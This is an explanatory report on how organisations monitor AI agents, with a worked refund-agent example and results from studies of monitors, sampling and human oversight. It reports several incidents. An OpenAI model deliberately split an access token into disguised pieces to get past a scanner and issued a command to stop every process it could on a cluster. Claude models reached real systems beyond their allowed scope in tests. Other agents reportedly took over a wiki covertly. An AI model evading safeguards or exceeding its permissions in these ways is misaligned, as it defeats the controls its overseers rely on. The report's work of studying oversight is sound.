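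Some harm happens in private. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and some of the twelve described safety tests or general warnings instead of individual cases. The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots, but even a large error would leave an enormous gap between estimated and recorded cases.

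The example also shows why a rising number of reports doesn't prove that a system is getting worse. Entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of harmful conversations rose by about two thirds. The number of conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to a third, even though more people were affected. A count of news stories can't separate these trends, because it also depends on how many people use the system and how interested journalists are.

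### Searching 481 million transcripts

Developers have records that nobody else can read, and can search them for faults that outsiders have missed or misunderstood. A search by Anthropic in 2026 shows how extensive these searches can be and how easily they can miss something.

The incidents happened during Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests, not in a customer's deployment. An outside partner had built the tests. According to the instructions, the Claude models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and disclosed three such incidents on 30 July.

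Anthropic's scan had missed some transcripts, which the company came across in August while gathering material for METR, a research organisation that had agreed to investigate the incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unidentified for about seven months.

Anthropic then extended the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. At two minutes per transcript, that review would have taken one person about 150 years of full-time work. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

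The search results are good evidence that there weren't many more incidents of the same kind, but finding four known cases is a weak test of how many the search would miss. A search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search, so the search may have been better at finding them than unfamiliar ones.

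The reviewer can also misjudge a transcript it does read. Anthropic tested newer automated monitors on the incidents and found that one type would have missed the case involving its model Claude Mythos 5. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. An affected organisation would not have been misled, because it knows its systems are real.

This kind of search cannot replace outside reports, because it covers only faults that someone has decided to look for. Anthropic's search for internet access would not have found a wrong refund or an invented discount. The retailer's staff can search a year of conversations for phone numbers in an afternoon, but they will not know to do so until a neighbour complains.

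### How complaints get lost

A complaint about the refund agent usually goes first to the retailer's support desk, where the same agent may answer it. At Who Gives A Crap, when the subscriber questioned the wrong price, the AI agent confirmed that price. A faulty agent can also mark the complaint as resolved, so it never reaches a person. The retailer could avoid this by sending every complaint about the agent's behaviour straight to an employee.

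Employees may still treat each complaint as an isolated mistake, refunding one shopper, apologising to another and closing both cases. When Anthropic's server faults made Claude's answers worse in 2025, users complained for weeks before the company understood the pattern. A pattern is even harder to notice when the complaints are divided among several customers. Suppose 20 retailers use the same agent and each gets one complaint a week that it gave out phone numbers. To each retailer this looks like an occasional lapse. The developer could see 20 cases a week, but only if the retailers pass them on.

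Suppose the agent gives out 100 neighbours' numbers a day. Thirty of those neighbours get an unwanted call, ten work out that the retailer was responsible, and two complain. If the retailer forwards one complaint in ten, the developer receives one report every five days, or one for every 500 numbers the agent gives out.

Someone who understands the fault can write to the developer directly. A good flaw report describes what the system did, when it happened and how to reproduce it. It also has to reach the right person. OpenAI sent its report on the Medicare website at 2.42 a.m. to an address that Services Australia had set up for security tips from the public. Staff found it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. A neighbour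 who writes to a general contact address about two unwanted phone calls can expect less attention than OpenAI got for a detailed report of a break-in at a government agency.

If a company doesn't respond, people can report a problem to a public database, but these databases depend mostly on news coverage. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, most of whom submit articles they happen to read. Mengesha and colleagues counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Human editors then decide which submissions to include, and they group reports on the same event.

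The OECD's monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to sort it. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, it had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (events that could plausibly lead to an incident), compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database. But the monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so later coverage can produce another entry for the same event.

The wiki case has at least three entries there. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) puts the events in spring 2024. Both dates are wrong, since the posts began in May 2026. The third entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the case with the attack on Hugging Face.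 Anyone who counted these entries without reading them would mistake one case for three incidents in three different years.

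## How do supervisors check a running system against policy?

A neighbour's complaint reaches the retailer only after something has gone wrong, and often by luck. Supervisors can also look for deviations themselves by comparing the agent's actions with its policy. They turn the policy into checkable rules, record what the agent does, and judge a selection of the records against those rules. They then escalate serious or unclear cases, intervene, and revise the rules if necessary.

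The last sentence of the retailer's policy requires the agent to pass a refund request to a human employee if the request fails any of the three conditions on the order's age, the delivery record and the amount. If the agent turns the shopper away instead, it breaks this rule, but the refund log doesn't record the violation because the agent made no payment.

### Turning the policy into a checkable rule

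A new employee would understand "pass every other refund request to a human", but a supervisor who has to count violations needs more detail. The retailer could write that if a shopper asks for money back and the order fails any of the three conditions, the agent must transfer the conversation to an employee before it ends, unless the shopper withdraws the request.

Ordinary software can check most of this, because the age of the order, the delivery status, the amount and the transfer are all in a database. Someone still has to read the conversation to find out whether the shopper asked for money back. "I want my $40 back" is clearly a request, but "I'm not paying for a parcel that came three weeks late" is harder to classify. If the rule were "treat shoppers fairly", supervisors would have to rely entirely on their own judgment, and two of them would soon count different things as violations.

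Many organisations have trouble with this step. Rao and colleagues based their NIST report on three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and how. They also wanted a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for when to review departures from it. The retailer might investigate only if there are more than ten wrongly refused requests in a day.

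The wording of a limit matters for the agent as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes new guidance the company gave its outside testers after Claude models reached real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers should write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), not descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). The description was false in those tests, but an instruction still applies when someone has left a connection open by mistake.

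### Recording what the agent did

A supervisor reviewing a conversation the next morning needs the messages, the agent's tool calls, any transfer to staff, and the order and delivery data as they were during the conversation. If the courier changes a parcel's status from "delivered" to "lost" overnight, a supervisor who sees only the new status will think a correct transfer was unnecessary. The record should also show which versions of the model, the instructions and the policy were in use.

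These data usually sit in separate systems. The developer may store the chat, while the courier stores the delivery status and the retailer stores the payments. Rao and colleagues list such scattered logs as a barrier to monitoring. To link these records, the retailer can give each conversation a number and attach it to every related entry. It should take the record of transfers from the staff's queue rather than from the agent's summary, since an agent can report a transfer that never happened.

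A good record lets other people check a supervisor's conclusions. When Wang and colleagues traced errors in failed test runs, their procedure required a particular step or line to be cited for each finding about where something happened. The retailer's supervisors could likewise mark the sentence in which the agent turned the shopper away.

Detailed records create a privacy problem, which the workshop participants also raised. The retailer could remove names and phone numbers from the records, but then reviewers wouldn't notice that the agent had given out a neighbour's number. If the retailer instead replaced each number with the words "phone number", reviewers could still see that the agent had given one out.

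### Random samples

Suppose 30 of the agent's 100,000 daily conversations break the transfer rule. If one person can review 100 conversations a day, reviewing all 100,000 would take 1,000 people.

Reviewing a random sample takes fewer people than reviewing every conversation, but still far too many. The violation rate is 0.0003, so by the rule of three the sample must contain about 3/0.0003 = 10,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one violation. Reading that many each day would take 100 people, who would find, on average, three of the day's 30 violations.

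Two people reading 200 random conversations have only a 6% chance of seeing one of the violations on a given day, but they can still find common faults that nobody thought to look for. If the agent starts getting something wrong in 1% of conversations, their sample has an 87% chance of including at least one example. The sample also gives the retailer a fair estimate of how common the fault is.

The retailer can review fewer conversations by sampling only those where the rule could have been broken. Perhaps 5,000 conversations a day concern an order that fails one of the conditions and end without a transfer. All 30 violations are among them, so the rate is 0.6%, and a sample of 500 gives the same 95% chance of including at least one violation. Reviewing that sample takes five people instead of 100, but they won't see faults in the other 95,000 conversations.

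### Alerts

An automated monitor is software, often another AI model, that checks a system's records and raises alerts. Unlike the staff, it can read all 100,000 conversations. Suppose it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations.

| | Violations | Other conversations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | about 1,000 | about 1,027 |
| Not flagged | 3 | about 98,970 | about 98,973 |
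| All | 30 | 99,970 | 100,000 |

Of the monitor's 1,027 alerts, 27 point to a real violation and 1,000 are false, so its precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is about 2.6%. If each person reviews 100 alerts a day, the retailer needs 11 people to read them. They will find 27 violations, nine times as many as the 100 people reading a random sample.

Precision can be this low even though the monitor seems accurate, because violations are so rare:

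precision = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If the monitor caught 100% of violations instead of 90%, its precision (the share of flagged conversations that break the rule) would increase only from 2.6% to 2.9%. If it still caught 90% but wrongly flagged 0.1% of other conversations instead of 1%, precision would increase to 21%, and two people could handle the alerts.

A real retailer wouldn't know that the monitor had missed three violations. Random sampling would help little, because staff would have to read about 62,500 of the 98,973 unflagged conversations to have a 95% chance of finding even one of them. Instead, employees can write 100 conversations that break the rule and mix them in with the real ones. If the monitor flags 90 of them, its true catch rate for conversations of this kind is probably between 84% and 96%. Real violations may be harder to spot than invented ones.

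### A second check

The retailer can have a second, slower and more thorough model check the 1,027 alerts before people see them. This is affordable because the second model processes only about 1% of the conversations. Many of the false alerts may come from shoppers who only asked how refunds work, and the second model might identify these as false if it has the full order history.

Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones. The staff then get about 24 real alerts and 50 false ones, so one person can do work that would otherwise take 11. But if the second model makes many of the same mistakes as the first, it might dismiss only half of the false alerts.

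| Set-up | Alerts for staff | Real violations among them | Precision | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 1,027 | 27 | 2.6% | 11 |
| Second check dismisses 95% of false alerts | 74 | 24 | 33% | 1 |
| Second check dismisses 50% of false alerts | 524 | 24 | 4.6% | 6 |

Either way, missed violations rise from about three to about six a day. That may be acceptable for a refused refund, but not for a more dangerous fault. The retailer can check the second model by having someone read 50 of the dismissed alerts each day, which would find a wrongly dismissed violation about once a week.

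### Judging a case the rule doesn't settle

One alert concerns a jacket that arrived 12 days ago with a broken zip. The shopper wrote, "The zip is broken. What can you do about it?" The delivery record is marked "delivered", so the agent is not allowed to pay a refund. It sent her instructions for repairing a zip, and the conversation ended.

The customer never asked for a refund, so the agent didn't break the rule as written. But she may well have wanted one, and an employee would probably have offered it. If the review form offers only "violation" and "no violation", the reviewer has to guess, and the gap in the rule won't appear in the statistics. The form therefore needs a third option for cases the rule doesn't settle.

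When two people judge some of the same records, their disagreements can also reveal unclear rules, although even experts often disagree about hard cases. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of patients monitored at home, three clinicians all agreed on the urgency of only 43% of 500 cases.

The share of matching judgements can be misleading when violations are rare, because two reviewers who nearly always answer "no violation" will agree most of the time without much thought. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

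κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) compared a program's judgements with a person's on whether an AI agent had really checked its own work. They agreed in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but the person had found a real check in only six cases, and the agreement expected by chance was about 76%. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was therefore only 0.29. The program had counted any repeated use of a calculator as a check.

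### Escalation and the three layers of oversight

The employee who reads the alert can call the shopper about her jacket but can't rewrite the policy or retrain the model. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three layers of oversight, which need different information and powers.

| Layer | What it does | Hospital example from Gaube and colleagues | The broken zip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Stops, changes or overrides single outputs before they cause harm | A radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient | An employee takes over while the shopper is still in the chat |
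| Systemic | Watches many cases and changes the system, the task or the organisation | A system designer tracks performance over time and eventually retrains the model | An analyst notices 40 similar conversations in a week and proposes a new rule |
| Compliance | Enforces laws and contracts | A compliance officer uses patients' reports to require retraining | A lawyer checks whether the shopper is entitled to a refund whatever the policy says |

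Some problems, such as unfairness between groups, are visible only to the analyst at the systemic layer. But the analyst can't see a pattern in cases that employees close without passing them on.

The retailer therefore needs to decide in advance what to pass on and to whom. It could send every unsettled case to the person who owns the policy, and alert the systemic layer when violations exceed ten a day. One NIST workshop participant complained that it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

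The retailer should also set rules for dismissing an alert. Anthropic used automated monitors to check the tasks on which it trains its models, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed some alerts as false positives, so flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company says it is tightening its criteria for dismissals. The retailer could ask reviewers for a written reason each time they dismiss an alert, which is manageable with 74 alerts a day but would be a great burden with 1,027.

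### Intervening and revising the rule

Supervisors can correct one result, take over a conversation, withdraw one of the agent's permissions or switch the agent off. In the jacket case, a phone call and an offer of a refund are enough. If the agent were turning away hundreds of shoppers an hour, the retailer should send all refund requests to staff until it finds the cause.

An automated monitor can also intervene by itself. Since the incidents in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic has used one that reacts when a model tries to escape its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If the alarm is false, the company loses one test run. But if the retailer's monitor ended every conversation it flagged, it would cut off about 1,000 innocent shoppers a day. Showing flagged shoppers a button that connects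 them to an employee would be better, since an unneeded button does little harm.

Restarting an interrupted agent is also risky. Wang and colleagues cite research in which agents restored from a saved state repeated actions they had already completed, including payments. The retailer should therefore check which refunds have already gone out before restarting the agent.

The policy's owner then has to decide how to treat the broken zip. She might decide that shoppers who report a fault and ask for help have requested a refund, unless they choose a repair or replacement. The retailer has to update the agent's instructions, the monitor and the reviewers' guide at the same time, or they will apply different rules.

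If the new rule's wider definition takes in 50 more conversations a day that end without a transfer, the daily number of violations rises from 30 to 80, although the agent behaves as before. The retailer should recount last month's records under the new rule before comparing them with this month's.

### Measuring drift

The retailer hadn't thought about broken zips because it used to sell few clothes. Supervisors can watch for such changes with a drift statistic, a number that shows how far current cases differ from earlier ones. A common choice is the population stability index:

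PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

The sum runs over types of case, where eᵢ is type i's share in the earlier period and aᵢ is its share now. A type adds zero if its share is unchanged and a positive amount if its share rose or fell.

| Reason for the refund request | Earlier share | Share this week | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost parcel | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| Returned goods | 40% | 35% | 0.007 |
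| Faulty goods | 10% | 25% | 0.137 |

The total PSI is about 0.17. By convention, analysts treat values below 0.1 as minor and values above 0.25 as a large shift, so 0.17 is worth investigating. Most of it comes from conversations about faulty goods, so those are the ones for the supervisor to read. With only 100 requests a week, chance alone would produce a PSI of about 0.02 on average.

Because the drift index measures change rather than harm, it will rise every Christmas even if the agent handles requests well. It also hardly moves in response to rare violations. If the agent wrongly refuses 30 shoppers a day, and transfers to staff therefore fall from 3% to 2.97% of conversations, that fall adds only about 0.000003 to the index. The index can show that the agent is facing different requests, but the retailer still needs reviews to learn whether the agent handles them correctly.

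### Six kinds of monitoring

The transfer rule covers only a small part of what can go wrong. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with its own gaps and obstacles.

| Category | Example for the refund agent | Problems found by Rao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still handle refund requests correctly? | Gradual decline is hard to detect, and reliable correct answers for comparison are often missing |
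| Operational | Does it answer promptly and stay connected to the courier's records? | Logs are scattered, and indirect costs such as human labour are hard to track |
| Human factors | Do shoppers understand why it refused them? | Little is known about users' intentions, and many people ignore feedback surveys |
| Security | Can someone trick it into paying? | Systems may behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
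| Compliance | Does it respect consumer law? | Laws are complex and changing, and few organisations track breaches of their terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Do some neighbourhoods get fewer refunds? | Measures of benefit are lacking, and incident logs miss harm spread thinly over many people |

The categories overlap, since a wrongly refused refund can be both a malfunction and a breach of the law. They are still a useful checklist because organisations tend to measure whatever they already have data on, which the workshop participants called the streetlight effect. The retailer needs only minutes to chart response times, but it would have to interview shoppers to learn whether they understood a refusal.

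Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature excerpts. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected this area. Participants also worried about the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of expanding human review as quickly as a system's use grows. For example, if the refund agent's conversations double to 200,000 a day, its alerts also double, and it needs 21 reviewers instead of 11.

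### OpenAI's monitor for long-running agents

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a system for monitoring agents that work for the company's own staff rather than its customers. OpenAI had given some employees access to a model that can work by itself for very long periods. The company's usual safeguards checked one action at a time, blocking forbidden actions and asking the user to approve sensitive ones.

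The model got around these safeguards. In one case, a scanner detected an access token, a kind of password for software, and blocked the model. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the scanner did not detect the token. The model wrote that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

A refund agent could get around a $200 payment limit by splitting a refund. If a shopper wants $300 back, the agent might pay $150 twice. A program that checks each payment separately will approve both.

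OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that follows its entire sequence of actions. If the model seems to be bypassing a user's restriction or a safety limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the record and decides whether to let the model continue. The employee who gave the model its task therefore also supervises it, while having an interest in seeing the task finished.

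To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and the company judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on that part of the computing cluster, but the command timed out before it could run. The low-severity rating seems too lenient here, since the outcome depended on luck.

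The replay also tested the safeguards on the kinds of failure that had prompted them, so it is weaker evidence about new kinds. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the first several weeks. The first version was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. The account doesn't include the number of alerts or the share that were false, so outsiders can't calculate the monitor's precision or tell how much work it creates.

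### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is trying a different approach, in which people check every case at first and fewer later. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the state added three medical AI pilots in October 2026. In one, an AI system from Nolla Health writes initial prescriptions for acne.

*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before it takes effect. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample. The system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, which limits the harm a wrong prescription can do.

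Nolla does most of the supervising of its own system. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which relaxes some state rules for 12 months, makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. Nolla must also follow an agreed safety protocol, and its terms of service may not exclude its liability for harm the system causes. The state's role resembles the compliance layer described by Gaube and colleagues.

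The stages provide less proof of safety than they might seem to. Even if the physicians find no error in the first 100 cases, the true error rate could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is 0.6%. The weekly samples can detect later problems, but slowly. If a new fault affects 1% of prescriptions and a physician checks 50 a week, each week's sample has about a 40% chance of including an affected one, which may be good enough for acne cream.

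In another Utah pilot, run by a company called Legion, review becomes lighter only if the system agrees with physicians often enough. The Utah Department of Commerce requires a physician to review the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician must agree with the system in more than 98% of them. The next 1,000 get a thorough review after the prescription is sent, and agreement must exceed 99%. After that, review covers a random sample each month. Legion must also send the state a monthly report of complaints, harm to patients and the system's rate of agreement with physicians.

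Even with clear thresholds, chance affects which systems pass. More than 98% agreement in 250 cases allows at most four disagreements. A system whose true agreement rate is only 97% would pass this stage about 13% of the time, and one with a true rate of 99% would fail about 11% of the time. The next 1,000 cases should reveal most of the weaker systems, but during that stage their prescriptions are issued without prior approval.

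Utah's medical board was concerned that Doctronic, a system that renews prescriptions, would authorise refills without the necessary clinical oversight. The state replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, and that the company had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to later review. When a physician disagrees with the system, reviewers analyse the case again and score its risk. This is a sensible use of the early stage, because one serious disagreement can matter more than ten trivial ones. The rate at which physicians agree with the system is also only as reliable as their judgement.

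### How much review an agent needs

Utah sets the amount of review by the number of patients. A supervisor can instead set a reliability target and calculate how many cases people must review to reach it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this in *READY or Not* for 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records. One question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered from the patient's record and stated its confidence. A review rule then determined which answers to accept and which to send to a clinician.

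For each system, the study chose the rule that met the accuracy target with the least human review on one set of cases, then tested it unchanged on new cases. Without help, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of its cases, but Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. A customer who compared only the accuracy figures would have had no reason to expect this gap. If the retailer handled 5,000 refunds a day at those rates, people would have to review 480 more of them with GPT-5.4 than with Sonnet 5.

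Such a difference can arise when one agent's low confidence predicts its errors better than the other's. As a simplified example, suppose two agents are each right in 72 of 100 cases and the target is 80, so reviewers have to correct eight errors. If half of the first agent's low-confidence answers are wrong, reviewers need to check 16 of them. If the second agent's confidence is unrelated to whether it is right, only 28% of the answers they check will be wrong, and they need to check 29.

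This assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. Chatrath and colleagues found that the share of cases that need review depends on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. In the simplified example, if reviewers correct only four out of five errors and never make a right answer wrong, they have to review 20 of the first agent's cases and 36 of the second's.

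## How often do human supervisors catch the fault?

In several recent experiments, people missed most of the faults that came without a warning, whereas the calculations for the retailer assumed that reviewers recognise most faults they see.

### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested 36 people who could program in Python, most at an intermediate level. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct. In two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. In the other two the code failed the checks, and a comment explained the problem. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functionality.

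Participants could not submit a task until the checks passed, so the visible failures were hard to overlook. They fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The table follows the 71 attempts from a first check to a repair.

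| What the participant did | Attempts (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect in that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test. The biggest drop was between the first two rows. Many people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its own code, which looks like supervision but was unlikely to expose the defect. In five attempts, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

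People who missed a defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 failed attempts. Time was a better sign of failure. Successful attempts took 10.8 minutes on average and failed ones took 5.8, though part of that gap may be the time needed to repair a defect after finding it.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, but there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

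After three tasks, the participants saw their results, and many learned that they had handed in faulty code. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. A visible failure may also have briefly made them more careful. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The latter result comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence.

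These rates don't transfer directly to a workplace. Two thirds of the tasks contained a fault, which should have made participants more suspicious than a supervisor whose agent is nearly always right. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth much effort. The average also depends on which defects the researchers chose, since participants fixed one in 75% of attempts and another in 8%.

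### Approval fatigue

Some agents ask for permission before each action, which gives their supervisor many small decisions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. (The command never ran.)

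Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Such a decline is called approval fatigue, in which people who have approved 50 harmless requests begin to approve the next one without reading it. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Testers who click quickly get through more requests, which could account for part of the decline.

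An automated monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the monitor would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic ran the study itself and used it to justify replacing most permission requests with the monitor. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where they had no files of their own to lose. A programmer whose own database is at risk may read the requests more carefully.

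Anthropic also reports that real users approve 97% of permission requests. A user who read every request would also approve nearly all of them if nearly all were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They seem to pay more attention to one large decision than to many small ones, although they may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

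Many users eventually stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users move from acting as a gate to acting as a switch.

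Anthropic considers this a sign of active monitoring, and it may be, but not every interruption means that a user caught a fault. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't include the faults that users let pass, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them.

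### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. It can lead a supervisor to follow a wrong recommendation, which is an error of commission, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alert, which is an error of omission.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission among radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 breast scans into standard categories of cancer risk, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

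Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category for 79.7% of scans when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Experience helped somewhat, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The study was small, with only five radiologists in the most experienced group, and it took place outside normal clinical work.

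Giving people time to check an answer doesn't always help. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people judge long answers from a GPT-4 model and research them online. The participants knew the model was usually, but not always, right. After their research they were more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, is a likely cause.

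Some studies find little or no automation bias, possibly because of who took part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies that found evidence of it and four that did not. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by working quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that did not find it all used experts doing tasks from their own field. The few studies that found it among such experts had much weaker evidence.

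This is a reason not to apply results from crowd workers to doctors, but it doesn't show that experts are safe. The survey compares studies that differ in many other ways, and the radiologists in the mammography experiment were also working in their own field.

Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person decided whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile, received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst, and could then change their answer.

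In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials with correct advice. For trials with wrong advice, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. By either measure, the cadets made this error about half as often as the public.

It is less clear that the cadets' training caused the difference. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets took it in 2025, after AI chatbots had become common. The cadets also scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, which is close to guessing. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the difference, but the groups may differ in other ways, such as motivation.

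Kahn and colleagues also count about 45% of trials in both groups as rejections of correct advice. That figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Still, a supervisor who ignores correct alerts can do as much damage as one who trusts wrong answers, and supervisors with a low rate of automation bias may still ignore correct alerts.

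### Rare faults

Most of these experiments contained far more faults than normal use does, and people tend to miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

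In some of those misses, people may have pressed the wrong key in haste. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect disappeared when people could take back a hasty answer. But Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) later found that people doing a harder search, of simulated airport luggage, still missed many rare targets even when they could take back an answer.

At the retailer's rate of 30 violations per 100,000 conversations, an employee who reads 100 random conversations a day sees a violation about once every 33 working days. She would be right 99.97% of the time if she always answered "no violation", so nothing in her daily work would show her that she had stopped paying attention. If she reads the automated monitor's alerts instead, she sees two or three violations a day, which should make it easier to stay alert. The number of false alarms therefore affects how well people review,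 as well as how many reviewers the retailer needs.

### Does adding a person improve the result?

A supervisor who catches some faults can still make the result worse by overruling correct decisions. Suppose software gets 90 of 100 decisions right. If a supervisor corrects four of the ten errors but wrongly changes six of the correct decisions, 88 decisions end up right. Her four corrections improve the result only if she wrongly changes three or fewer.

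Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of more than 100 experiments. They used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations:

g ≈ (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, with a small correction for small samples), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination improved on the better performer when that was the person, and fell short when it was the AI. Recchia and colleagues note that the overall loss did not appear when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

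Most of those experiments predated today's generative AI, so the same researchers repeated the analysis with newer systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of −0.35 puts the average combination at about the 36th percentile of the better performer's results.

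The second comparison uses only 171 effect sizes, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The results varied greatly, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. People and AI did better together when they handled different parts of a task, though the analysis can't show that this division caused the improvement. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

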